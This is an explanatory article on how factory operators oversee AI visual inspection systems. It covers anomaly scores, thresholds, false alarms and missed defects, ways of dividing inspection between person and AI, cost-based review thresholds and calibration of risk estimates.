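# How operators oversee AI inspection errors on production lines

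## How AI inspection works on a production line

Visual inspection is the part of quality control in which a person or machine looks at a product and decides whether it can go on to the next stage or to the customer. Typical defects include scratches, smudged print, badly soldered joints and particles floating in a medicine. People still do much of this work by eye, but some factories now give part of it to AI software that has learned from example images what a good product or a defect looks like. The software seldom works alone. Operators check the items it rejects, correct its mistakes, and sort the images it learns from.

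### From camera to rework or scrap

*Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for inspecting the print on the chassis of Philips electric shavers. A camera photographs each chassis, and software removes the background so that it cannot affect the later steps. After a preliminary check of the print, a second program compares the chassis with what it has learned from 50 images of good ones. It returns a single number, the anomaly score, which rises as the chassis looks less like them.

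Engineers set a threshold for that number. A chassis that scores below it passes, and one that scores above it is flagged as possibly defective. A third program then tries to identify the fault as a fingerprint, a smudge or an interrupted print. This program also estimates its own uncertainty, and a person reviews any unit it cannot classify with confidence. Identifying the fault is useful because each kind points to a different cause earlier in production, such as a misaligned printing jig or a dusty stencil. The whole sequence takes about one second per image with the slower of two classifiers. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues have timed the steps and tested the classifier, but they have not yet evaluated the complete sequence in operation.

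Factories handle flagged products in quite different ways. On the circuit-board line described in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Rao, Heidary and Williams, 2023), an operator checks every connection the machine has flagged and marks it good or bad. A second operator then examines the bad ones under a microscope and records each as either a false alarm or a fault beyond repair. The pharmaceutical line in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) automatically rejects flagged plastic vials and shows the operator a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that look most abnormal. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), an AI computed a quality score for each electronic product that workers inspected at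 a Siemens factory in Zug.

Whoever makes the final decision, the item then returns to the line, goes to rework or is scrapped. A defective item that gets past every check, human and automatic, is called an escape. Defects are cheaper to fix when early stations catch them. Rao and colleagues cite a 1997 estimate that reworking a faulty board just after the solder paste is printed costs a tenth as much as after the soldering oven, and a fiftieth as much as after the electrical test.

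Inspection software can only detect faults that are visible in the camera image. *Evaluation of different defect-inspection setups for injection molding parts* tested the same detection software with three ways of filming moulded plastic parts. The software found significantly fewer defects when the part turned around its own axis than in the other two setups, because the rotation did little to make the weld lines visible.

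### Three ways to recognise a defect

The oldest kind of automatic inspection uses rules. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes its use on circuit boards. Software measures each soldering spot in an image, such as how far a component has shifted or rotated, and a test engineer specifies which values are acceptable. Anything outside the limits goes to a manual inspection station, where an operator can see which measurement failed. Rules work less well for products that vary harmlessly. Ferrari and colleagues give the example of liquid in a vial, where a moving bubble can look much like a foreign particle. Hand-written rules often fail to tell the two apart, and rules tuned to one product and camera position are hard to transfer to another.

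A trained classifier instead learns from examples to tell good products from defective ones. People label images of both, then train a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The review *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) lists a classifier that reached 98% accuracy in a stoneware factory. A classifier can also identify the type of defect, but it needs defective examples, and a well-run factory produces few of them. For the shaver classifier, Sapoutzoglou and colleagues had only 10 to 15 real training images of each fault, so they added artificial ones. Their best version identified the correct fault in 83% of 24 real test images. They also warn that a classifier trained on few examples may confidently mislabel a new kind of defect as a familiar one.

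In machine learning, a label is a judgement that a person records about a training image, such as "good", "defective" or "scratched". On a factory floor, a label is more often the printed thing on a box or bottle, and checking labels means making sure that each is the right one and that customers can read it. The two senses are easy to confuse on the shaver line, where the label "smudged" belongs to a photograph but records a fault in the printing on the product. Many image labels come from ordinary review work. On Rao and colleagues' circuit-board line, for example, the data include an "operator label" from the first check and a "repair label" from the microscope.

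Because examples of defects are scarce, anomaly detectors learn from good parts alone. One widely used design, PatchCore, keeps a memory of what good parts look like. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) tests a version that divides each image into a grid of 784 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers describing its texture and shape. The software then measures how far each patch lies from the nine most similar patches in memory. The image's score is the largest of these distances, so a single odd patch, such as one showing a small scratch, is enough to flag the image.

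The vial system of Ferrari and colleagues instead uses a network trained on about 2.8 million image patches to redraw images of good vials. It redraws each camera image as if the vial were good, and where the redrawn image differs from the photograph, the vial probably has a defect. In one test, the network redrew a burn on the plastic as a bubble because its training images included bubbles but no burns, and the mismatch revealed the burn.

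Such detectors can catch a fault that nobody anticipated. However, they generally cannot identify the fault, and they also flag good parts that look unusual, so the shaver system puts a classifier after its anomaly detector. *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection in Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that a factory still needs images of defects to validate the detector and choose its threshold before production starts.

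### False alarms, missed defects and the threshold

All three methods make the same two kinds of error. A false alarm, which the electronics industry calls a false call, is a flag on a good item. A missed defect is a defective item that the AI passes as good. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection* (Aust, Mitrovic and Pons, 2021) describes how the consequences differ for aircraft engine blades. A false alarm wastes money on needless repair or scrapping, while a missed defect can wreck an engine and kill people.

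Raising the threshold rejects fewer good items but misses more defective ones, and lowering it does the opposite, because the two groups' scores overlap. For example, a good part with a speck of dust on it may score higher than a bad part with a faint crack, so any threshold low enough to catch the cracked part also rejects the dusty one.

Ferrari and colleagues faced this trade-off when they moved from judging single regions of a vial to judging whole strips of five. They rejected the entire strip if any one region looked bad. This let fewer defective strips through but threw away more good ones, so they had to retune their thresholds to bring the number of good strips rejected back within limits. The customer tested whether the machine did at least as well as human inspectors on the same 261 products. The final version had a balanced accuracy of 96.4%, the average of the share of defective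 items and the share of good items judged correctly.

Abbas and colleagues set their threshold without using any defective examples. They chose the score that 90% of the good training images stay below, so one in ten good images falls above the threshold by design. This roughly sets the false alarm rate in advance, but the rate of missed defects is unknown until someone tests the system on real defects. The right threshold depends on how much each type of error costs the factory.

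Moving the threshold cannot reduce false alarms and missed defects at the same time. Reducing both requires a better image, a better model or a second check on flagged items. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reviews several such checks and finds that they can remove many false alarms, but warns that an overly aggressive filter may also suppress genuine defects.

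### Why most flags are false

An example line makes 1,000 units an hour, of which 1% are defective. Its AI inspector, which is good by most standards, catches 95% of the defective units (its detection rate) and flags 5% of the good ones as defective.

Each hour, the line produces 10 defective units and 990 good ones. On average, the AI flags 9.5 of the defective units and misses one every two hours. It also flags 5% of the good units, or 49.5 an hour. The operator at the review station therefore receives 59 flagged units an hour, about one a minute, and roughly five out of six are good.

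The cause is the rarity of defects. A small share of a very large group outnumbers nearly all of a very small one. If *p* is the share of units that are defective, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of good units that the AI flags, then

share of flags that are genuine = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

which here comes to 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16%. With the same AI on a line where 10% of units were defective, 68% of flags would be genuine. At 1% defective, the AI would have to flag fewer than one good unit in a hundred before even half of its flags were right.

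The next table shows how different thresholds might affect the example line. The middle row shows the line as described, and the other two use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Defects caught | Good units flagged | Flags per hour | False alarms per hour | Missed defects per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 15% | 158.4 | 148.5 | 0.1 |
| As described | 95% | 5% | 59 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
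| Higher | 85% | 1% | 18.4 | 9.9 | 1.5 |

Even at the higher setting, more than half of the flags are false, and the line now misses three times as many defects as before.

Results on real lines can be worse than this. In Rao and colleagues' data, which cover nine days of production and about 6 million soldered pins, the automatic inspection flagged about 0.4% of the pins. The operator judged only about 4% of the flagged pins to be real defects, and the microscope confirmed 80.5% of those, so about 3% of the flags were confirmed as real defects. In the circuit-board data that Pfab and Rothering used, about 99% of the flagged spots were false calls. They take this as a sign of deliberately cautious settings, since a missed defect does much more harm downstream than an unnecessary check. Both datasets come from conventional optical inspection machines, so they are weak evidence of how well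 newer AI performs. A learning system can also err towards false alarms. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) found about 85% accuracy on a kitchen-hood line, and most of the errors were false alarms on white hoods.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when defects are rare, and Pfab and Rothering criticize earlier research in their field on this point. On the example line, the AI judges 95% of all units correctly, but a machine that passed every unit without inspecting it would be right about 99% of them.

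The AI passes 941 units each hour. About one in 1,900 of these is defective, compared with one in 100 before inspection.

### How well people inspect without help

A widely repeated figure puts the error rate of human inspectors at 20 to 30 percent. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, traces it to work by Drury and Fox from 1975. The figure applies to complex inspection tasks. For very simple accept-or-reject tasks, the paper gives a minimum of one error in a thousand.

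More recent measurements of human inspection accuracy vary widely. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* reports that people who inspect every machined product find 50 to 80% of the defective ones, and that reaching the upper end takes considerable training. Aust and colleagues showed 24 photographs of engine blades to 50 people who work with them. The participants judged 86.8% of the clean blades and 66.8% of the dirty ones correctly, and expertise did not significantly affect accuracy. Their paper also collects results from other trades, including 67% for piston rings and 76% for acoustic tiles.

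See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* is more useful than most studies because it reports the two errors separately. In it, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than the 80% that See gives as the industry average, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. On the example line, inspectors with those rates would stop 355 units an hour to catch 8.5 defects. This case is unusual, since See and colleagues note that in manufacturing as a whole, people miss defects much more often than they raise false alarms.

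*Artificial Intelligence-Based Smart Quality Inspection for Manufacturing* credits Sinclair with an old scheme that divides human inspection into four steps: presenting the item, searching it for possible flaws, deciding whether a flaw puts it outside the specification, and acting. Searching and deciding are the hard steps. An inspector may miss a scratch, or may notice it and wrongly judge it acceptable, and the two errors need different remedies.

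The US aviation regulator's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (FAA, 1996) distinguished failures of search from failures of decision. Twelve airline inspectors looked for cracks around rivets on test panels while cameras recorded them. The researchers counted a search failure if an inspector moved straight past a cracked rivet, and a decision failure if the inspector paused for a closer look and then moved on. In the eleven usable sets of recordings, inspectors located only 44 to 69% of the cracked rivets. They varied far more in how many of the located cracks they recognised. One inspector recognised every crack found and raised no false alarms, but caught only 48% overall because the search had missed the rest. Another searched about equally well but recognised only 44% of the cracks located, and so caught 20%. Many of the cracks were smaller than airlines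 expect anyone to see, which made the test harsh, so the distinction between search and decision failures matters more for factories than the absolute detection rates.

Decisions can also become crude when one person has to do both jobs. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001) reports that ten subjects who did both in a laboratory task often used simple rules, such as stopping after a single scan or rejecting every possible defect they found.

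An AI that marks a suspicious spot on an image takes over most of the search, which is the part of inspection people do worst. The operator mainly has to make the decision, and See and colleagues expect any trouble people have with deciding to become more prominent as a result. No person searches the 941 units an hour that the AI passes on the example line unless the factory arranges for it.

### Relying on the AI too much or too little

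Overreliance means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong. For example, an operator might scrap a good unit because the AI flagged it, or notice a defect and ignore it because the AI passed the unit. Underreliance means rejecting the AI's output when it is right. An override, a decision that contradicts the AI's, is therefore correct only when the AI is wrong. On the example line, operators should override 49.5 of the 59 flags each hour.

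*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) summarises experiments in which people lost trust in machines after seeing them err, especially when the machine acted on its own. Trust could recover over time if the machine only gave advice. The same body of work found that people who rely too heavily on a machine may overlook cases that need their own judgement.

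Underreliance is a bigger risk than it may seem, because an operator who correctly dismisses five of every six flags can easily dismiss the genuine one too. Suppose operators on the example line wrongly clear one genuine flag in ten. Nearly one defective unit an hour then goes back among the good ones, about twice as many as the AI misses. The line as a whole catches 85.5% of its defects, even though the AI catches 95%.

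## Dividing inspection between operator and AI

On the example line, the operator can clear a unit that the AI has flagged but cannot stop one that the AI has passed. This division of work lowers detection because the operator's mistakes on defective units add to the AI's own. The same operator and AI would make a different mix of errors if the factory divided the work differently.

### Four arrangements

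Under flag review, the operator sees only the units the AI flags, and the line rejects a unit only if both judge it defective. Rao and colleagues' circuit-board line works this way. Sanjaya, Ahsan and colleagues (2025) divide the inspection of solid-state drive cases similarly in *An investigation of defect inspection performance through human-robot collaboration*. A camera on a robot arm does the fast work, and a person oversees it. Flag review suits fast lines with few defects, because the operator on the example line looks at 59 units an hour instead of 1,000. It also suits products that are expensive to scrap. It is a poor choice where a missed defect could injure someone, since nobody looks at what the AI passes.

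In assisted inspection, the operator judges every unit while viewing the AI's score or heatmap and makes the final decision, as workers did in the *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* experiment at Siemens. The operator can still catch faults the AI misses. Because someone has to look at every unit, this arrangement suits slower lines and products valuable enough to justify the time.

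Under double inspection, the operator and the AI each judge every unit without seeing the other's verdict, and either can reject it. This is the natural choice when escapes are very costly. A version that takes less operator time sends the operator only the units the AI passed, which on the example line means 941 units an hour. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* tests this version on security-screening images under the name "Reject-priority". The paper recommends it where safety comes first, and an alternative called "Clear-priority" where efficiency does.

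The last arrangement, AI search, divides the work on each unit. The AI marks suspicious places and the operator decides whether each one is acceptable. This suits large or crowded products such as circuit boards, and faults whose limits are a matter of judgement, such as a light scratch on a visible surface. In See and colleagues' paper, Khalandi suggests that augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a person's view of the real part, could take over the search almost entirely. If the operator checks only the marked places, the errors combine as they do under flag review.

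Some inspection should stay with people alone. See and colleagues note that small production runs may not justify the cost of automatic equipment. But Drury argues in the same paper that people are ineffective at finding defects on lines where only one unit in a million is defective. At the example line's speed, an inspector would see one defective unit every 1,000 hours. For such lines, Drury advises watching for shifts in the production process that make defects more likely.

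### Combined error rates

Suppose that the operator on the example line, inspecting alone, catches 90% of defective units (*d*₂) and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones (*f*₂). Let *d*₁ be the AI's detection rate and *f*₁ the share of good units it flags. Suppose also that the AI's errors and the operator's are independent, so that the operator is as likely to catch a defect the AI missed as any other, and the probabilities multiply.

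Flag review rejects a unit only if both inspectors do:

detection rate = *d*₁*d*₂ = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

good units rejected = *f*₁*f*₂ = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

Under double inspection, a defective unit escapes only if both miss it, and a good unit survives only if both pass it:

detection rate = 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) = 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5%

good units rejected = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

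With 10 defective and 990 good units an hour, this gives:

| Arrangement | Detection rate | Escapes per hour | Good units rejected per hour | Units the operator inspects per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 0.5 | 49.5 | 0 |
| Operator alone | 90% | 1.0 | 49.5 | 1,000 |
| Flag review | 85.5% | 1.45 | 2.5 | 59 |
| Double inspection | 99.5% | 0.05 | 96.5 | 1,000 |

Compared with the AI alone, flag review saves 47 good units an hour but lets nearly one more defective unit escape. This is worthwhile only if an escape costs less than about 50 wrongly rejected units. Double inspection rejects 47 more good units an hour than the AI alone and prevents 0.45 escapes, which is worthwhile only if an escape costs more than about 105 wrongly rejected units. Between those two figures, the factory would do best to use the AI alone at its present threshold, even before counting the operator's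 wages.

Flag review also cannot catch every defect. Even if the AI flagged every defective unit, the operator would still clear one in ten of them, so one an hour would get through unless the reviewing improved.

Assisted inspection has no formula of this kind, because an operator who has seen the AI's score no longer makes an independent judgement. Its limits are still easy to calculate. An operator who always chose the correct judgement when theirs and the AI's differed would let through 0.05 defective units an hour and reject only 2.5 good ones, the best figure in each column. One who always chose the wrong judgement would let through 1.45 defective units an hour and reject about 97 good ones. An operator who always copied the AI would get the same results as the AI alone.

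Evidence from outside manufacturing suggests that people get little of the possible benefit of combining their judgment with an AI's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of people judged 62.5% of items correctly and an AI 65.3%, but they often erred on different items. Choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have scored more than ten percentage points above both. Yet an automatic rule for choosing between the answers did little better than the more accurate of the two alone, and AI help changed people's accuracy by only a few points, sometimes lowering it.

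The table exaggerates the differences between the arrangements because it holds each inspector's strictness fixed. When either the operator or the AI can reject a unit, both can be more lenient. Suppose engineers raise the AI's threshold to the higher setting considered earlier, where it catches 85% of defects and flags 1% of good units. Double inspection then rejects 59 good units an hour instead of 97 and still lets through only 0.15 defective ones. Compared with the AI alone at its original threshold, it lets through far fewer defective units and rejects about nine more good ones an hour, so the main remaining argument for using the AI alone is the cost of the operator's time.

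*The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) reached a similar result with a mathematical model of two human inspectors. It first calculated the rewards and penalties that would make each inspector suitably strict, then compared ways of combining the two inspectors. Two inspectors did better than one, but the method of combining them changed overall performance by only 5 to 10%.

However, people are harder to adjust than software. *A study of the Quality Inspection Task* (Kulkarni, 2015) reviews research in which observers responded fairly sensibly to the consequences of their errors but avoided very strict or very lenient thresholds, even when those would have worked best. Engineers can set an AI's threshold anywhere, so it makes sense to adapt the AI to the arrangement and ask less of the operator.

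### When both find the same defects hard

The two inspectors' errors are seldom quite independent, because some defects, such as faint cracks, are hard for both the camera and the operator to see. Let *c* be the amount by which the chance that both catch a defect exceeds *d*₁*d*₂. Shared difficulty raises the share of defects caught under flag review to *d*₁*d*₂ + *c* and lowers the share caught under double inspection to *d*₁ + *d*₂ − *d*₁*d*₂ − *c*. In the extreme case, where the operator misses every defect that the AI misses, double inspection catches 95%, no more than the AI alone, and flag review catches 90%.

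Two recent studies have measured how much the errors of people and AI overlap, though neither concerns factory inspection. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to recognise synthetic images presented as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's correctness and any one model's was 0.26 to 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both were right and wrong on the same images. Between pairs of models, it was 0.66 to 0.84. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found correlations of 0.41 between people and an AI and 0.60 between two AIs.

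If the two inspectors' results on defective units have correlation *r*, then *c* equals *r* times the square root of *d*₁(1 − *d*₁)*d*₂(1 − *d*₂). The same formula, with *f* in place of *d*, applies to good units that look bad to both. The next table shows how a correlation of 0.3 on both kinds of unit would affect the example line.

| Arrangement | Escapes per hour, independent errors | Escapes per hour, correlation 0.3 | Good units rejected per hour, independent errors | Good units rejected per hour, correlation 0.3 |
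|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag review | 1.45 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 16.6 |
| Double inspection | 0.05 | 0.25 | 96.5 | 82.4 |

Double inspection lets through about five times as many defective units as the simple formula predicts, and flag review rejects nearly seven times as many good ones, so each arrangement loses much of its main advantage. A factory considering either one should measure the overlap on its own products, because the simple formulas may overstate the benefit.

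The two studies also suggest that a second AI is usually a weaker check on the first than a person is. The person's independence from the AI depends partly on what the factory provides. An operator who judges the AI's photograph cannot see a fault that the camera failed to capture, such as the weld lines that rotation hid on the moulded parts. An operator who can hold the part under a different light may find faults that the AI could not.

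The order of inspection matters too. Both *The Two-Inspector Problem* and Sylla (1993), in *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks*, warn of a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect fewer of the defects at each successive reinspection. Earlier checks have removed most defects, and people are less likely to report a defect when defects are rare. Kulkarni describes a 1971 experiment by Williges in which signal frequency affected observers more than the rewards for spotting signals did.

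On the example line, one in 1,900 of the units the AI passes is defective, and an operator who sees only those units would probably catch fewer than 90% of the defective ones. This is a reason to keep the flagged units in the operator's stream under double inspection. They add 59 units an hour and raise the share of defective units the operator sees to one in 100.

### Experiments before deep learning

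Long before factories had neural networks, *Human and machine performance in an inspection task* (Drury and Sinclair, 1983) compared human inspectors with a prototype inspection machine on the same 162 metal cylinders. For each of four fault types, the researchers plotted the machine's detection rate against its false alarm rate, then compared every inspector with that curve. The inspectors did significantly better. The machine could locate most of the faults, but it was less consistent than the inspectors at judging which were acceptable.

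Hou, Lin and Drury studied this division of strengths in 1993. According to Kulkarni, their experiment used circuit boards with surface-mounted components and varied the number of components, their contrast with the background, and the visual noise in the image, with three levels of each, for 27 combinations. They combined speed, detections and false alarms into a single score based on cost. They concluded that a machine should search and a person should decide, and that this would beat either working alone. They based this conclusion partly on the cylinder results, so it is not fully independent confirmation of them.

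In *A comparison between manual and hybrid methods in parts inspection*, Mital, Govindaraju and Subramani (1998) compared a hybrid method with purely manual inspection in a generic manufacturing task. The hybrid method took substantially less time and produced fewer errors, but they cautioned that costs also needed careful thought.

Sylla, at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, started from signal detection theory, which separates an inspector's sensitivity from their criterion, while a simple error rate mixes the two. Sensitivity is how well the inspector can tell defective items from good ones, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before calling something a defect. An AI's threshold is one such criterion. Sylla's 1993 paper used the theory to model ways of pairing a person with machine vision, and treated the inspector as conservative, meaning reluctant to report a defect.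 *Experimental investigation of human and machine-vision arrangements in inspection tasks* (Sylla, 2002) then studied how to arrange the two in an experiment.

A group at Clemson University built software to test ways of dividing inspection between a person and a computer under controlled conditions. *A visual inspection simulator for hybrid environments* (Jiang, Bingham and colleagues, 2002) describes a simulated circuit-board inspection task that a person, a computer or both together can perform. *Evaluation of best system performance* (Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues, 2003) compares three systems: one in which a person did everything, one in which the computer searched and the person decided, and one in which the two shared both searching and deciding. The shared system performed best.

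That result departs from the strict division that Hou, Lin and Drury had favoured. A likely explanation is that when the computer does all the searching, nobody finds the defects it misses. When the operator searches too, they may catch those defects, much as a second inspector does in double inspection.

The 2003 experiment also varied the system's response bias, or its readiness to call something a defect, and the "risky" system was the most accurate. In signal detection theory, "risky" is the opposite of "conservative" and usually describes an inspector that reports a defect on slight evidence, much like an AI with a low threshold. In a factory, the word might wrongly suggest letting doubtful products through.

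A risky machine probably works well with a person because its errors are mostly false alarms, which are easier to correct than missed defects. An operator can dismiss a false alarm after looking at one marked spot, but has to search the whole board to find a missed defect. The example line follows the same pattern under flag review. The operator and AI together reach a balanced accuracy of 94.2% with the lower threshold described earlier, at which the AI catches 99% of defects and flags 15% of good units. They reach 92.6% with the original threshold and 88.2% with the higher one.

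However, the lower threshold requires 158 reviews an hour instead of 59, and the calculation assumes that the operator remains just as careful when 94% of the flags are false. *Measurement of human trust in a hybrid inspection system* (Jiang, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2004) gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because it found that people's trust in such a system depended on whether it raised false alarms or missed defects.

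### What newer AI changes

The old advice to let machines search and people decide was based on machines that were bad at deciding. Trained classifiers can now make some of those decisions, and Ferrari and colleagues' vial line already rejects flagged products automatically. The 1983 comparison is therefore poor evidence against automatic decisions today.

It is better evidence about anomaly detectors, which have much the same strengths and weaknesses as the prototype machine. They can locate something unusual but cannot directly determine whether the customer would accept it. There is still a good case for leaving the decision to a person where a factory has few images of defects or often meets new ones. Operators may also prefer this. Several on the kitchen-hood line in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

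As in the old experiments, inspectors still overlook faint defects and become reluctant to report rare ones. But the machine's share of the errors has changed, and it varies so much between products that no ranking of arrangements from 1993 or 2003 can settle the choice for a particular line. In *An MILP Model for Optimizing Quality Inspection Allocation*, Gabellini (2025) instead uses a model to select the inspection technology and the share of items to inspect so as to keep costs down. Gabellini found significant savings in a case from the car industry, partly from combining people with machines.

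A factory can also use different arrangements for different units. The review *Theoretical issues in the design of visual inspection systems* (2004) listed dividing work between person and machine in real time as an unsolved problem. One way to do it is to use an AI that estimates its own uncertainty, decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person, as the classifier on the shaver line does.

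## Choosing which items the operator reviews

On the example line, the AI flags every unit that scores above a single threshold, and the operator checks every flagged unit. A unit just above the threshold gets the same check as one with an obvious crack, while a unit just below it gets none. With two thresholds, the AI can pass units with low scores, reject units with high scores and send the rest to the operator.

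*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) sets out this rule mathematically. Muric and Minton list industrial inspection among the framework's uses, although their own system matches database records. They treat the score as a probability, so each threshold is a level of risk, and a factory can work out its thresholds from what its errors cost.

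### Setting the thresholds from costs

Suppose that a review on the example line costs 0.50 euros, an escape costs 200 euros and scrapping a good unit costs 20 euros. The reviewer catches 90% of defective units and, for now, never rejects a good one. If a unit has probability *p* of being defective, each treatment has this average cost in euros:

pass: 200*p*

reject: 20(1 − *p*)

review: 0.50 + 0.10 × 200*p* = 0.50 + 20*p*

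Review costs less than passing when 0.50 + 20*p* is below 200*p*, which means when *p* is above about 0.28%. It costs less than rejecting when 0.50 + 20*p* is below 20 − 20*p*, which means when *p* is below about 49%. The AI should therefore pass units with a risk under 0.28%, reject those over 49% and send the rest to the operator. For a review cost *R*, an escape cost *E*, a scrap cost *S* and a reviewer's detection rate *d*₂, the thresholds are:

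lower threshold = *R* / (*d*₂*E*)

upper threshold = (*S* − *R*) / (*S* + (1 − *d*₂)*E*)

Scrapping a unit that has an even chance of being good is worthwhile, even though a review costs only 0.50 euros, because the reviewer lets one defective unit in ten through. Each defective unit sent for review therefore costs 20 euros on average in escapes, as much as scrapping a good one. With a perfect reviewer, the upper threshold would rise to 97.5%, while the lower one would hardly change. Muric and Minton assume perfect reviewers to keep their analysis simple. A factory that set its thresholds on that assumption would send people many units that are almost certainly defective, and some of those would get through.

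Reviewers who reject good units affect the lower threshold more than the upper one. The operator in the earlier comparison of arrangements wrongly rejected 5% of good units. Accounting for that error raises the lower threshold from 0.28% to 0.83% but reduces the upper one only to 47%.

If nobody is available to review, the factory needs only one threshold. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the standard rule, which is to divide the cost of a false rejection by the combined cost of a false rejection and a false acceptance. Here that is 20/220, or 9.1%. A review saves the most, almost 16 euros, at this level of risk, where passing and rejecting are equally expensive.

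The example line's three thresholds, from the earlier table, divide its output into four score bands. The next table shows what each treatment would cost per hour in each band.

| AI's score | Units per hour | Share defective | Cost if passed (euros) | Cost if rejected (euros) | Cost if reviewed (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | 841.6 | 0.01% | 20 | 16,830 | 423 |
| Lower to original | 99.4 | 0.40% | 80 | 1,980 | 58 |
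| Original to higher | 40.6 | 2.5% | 200 | 792 | 40 |
| Above the higher threshold | 18.4 | 46% | 1,700 | 198 | 179 |

The cheapest policy is to pass the lowest band and review the other three. Including the second-lowest band in the review raises the operator's load from 59 to 158 units an hour and saves the factory only 22 euros. That saving depends on the operator's error rate. If the operator wrongly rejects 5% of good units, reviewing the band costs 157 euros, and passing it becomes cheaper.

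In the highest band, rejecting costs only slightly more than reviewing. The units in this band differ in risk, and if the AI can pick out those with a risk above 49%, it should reject them without a review.

Leaving the cost of human review out of a cost comparison favors AI models that leave many items to a person. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), which compares AI models for inspecting power lines from drones, includes a cost for each of these items. If that cost were zero, a model that left every item to a person would have a total cost of zero.

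When the queue at the review station limits how many units the operator can check, the factory has to choose the ones most useful to review. Muric and Minton point out that if all errors cost the same, these are the units with probabilities closest to 50%. On the example line, they are the units with a risk of around 9%. Reviewing a unit with a 5% risk saves 8.50 euros, the same as reviewing one with a 27.5% risk.

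The benefit of each extra review shrinks as the operator reviews more items. In Muric and Minton's simulations of 10,000 items, performance improved quickly as people reviewed the most doubtful items and then levelled off. For their own record-matching system, they estimated that reviewing under 3% of cases would be enough for very high accuracy. They based this estimate on the model's own probabilities because they had no correct answers to compare with.

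### Calibration

An AI is calibrated if the risks it assigns match the actual defect rates. For example, about 1% of the units it gives a 1% risk should be defective.

The two-threshold rule fails when the AI's risk estimates are inaccurate. If the AI gives a risk of 0.1% to units whose real risk is 1%, the rule passes them at an average cost of 2 euros each, when reviewing them would have cost 0.70 euros. If the AI overestimates small risks, the operator spends time reviewing units that are almost certainly good.

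Many scores are not probabilities. PatchCore's anomaly score, for example, is a distance. A neural-network classifier produces numbers between 0 and 1, but these may not match how often the outcomes actually occur, even when the classifier is accurate.

*Beyond CLIP* (Megahed and Chen, 2026) gives the example of CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. In earlier work by Megahed and colleagues, CLIP classified 97.5% of textile images correctly after receiving 50 reference images of each class. Yet across their manufacturing examples, its defect probabilities clustered near 50% for good and defective products alike. These probabilities are good enough for a single cut-off at 50%, but under the two-threshold rule with the costs above, every unit would go to review or scrap.

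A model's confidence can also be too low. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a prototype that identified the type of defect in 268 of 270 test images of steel surfaces, an accuracy of 99.3%. It referred images to a person when its confidence was below 90%, which was the case for 237 of them (88%). Both of its errors were among the 14 images with confidence below 60%. It had classified the other 223 referred images correctly, with an average confidence of about 80%. A cut-off at 60% would therefore have caught both errors with 14 reviews, though nobody could have known this before the test.

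A common remedy is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Megahed and Chen use the form

calibrated probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)))))

where *s* is the raw score, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit a separate set of labelled images. The method stretches or shifts the scores but normally keeps their order, so it cannot make a weak model better at telling good units from defective ones. Megahed and Chen tried it with three models on five products. It improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, in 13 of the 15 combinations.

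The calibration sets contained equal numbers of good and defective images, but only 1% of the units on the example line are defective. A defect probability learned from a balanced set is therefore far too high for this line. Engineers can correct it by converting it to odds, dividing by 99 (the number of good units for each defective one), and converting the result back to a probability. A predicted risk of 50% then becomes 1%, and 90% becomes 8.3%. Without this correction, the line would scrap units that an operator should review.

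*Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual ways to check calibration, in a study using images of logos printed on Philips shavers. A reliability diagram groups items by their stated probability and shows how often the event happened in each group. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each group. Rožanec and colleagues warn that this average becomes uninformative when most items fall into a few groups.

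That is a serious problem on a line with few defects, where nearly every unit has a stated risk close to zero. The average mainly reflects the obviously good units and gives little information about the lower threshold. To check that threshold directly at a true risk of 0.28%, an engineer would need about 3,600 labelled units to expect even ten defective ones.

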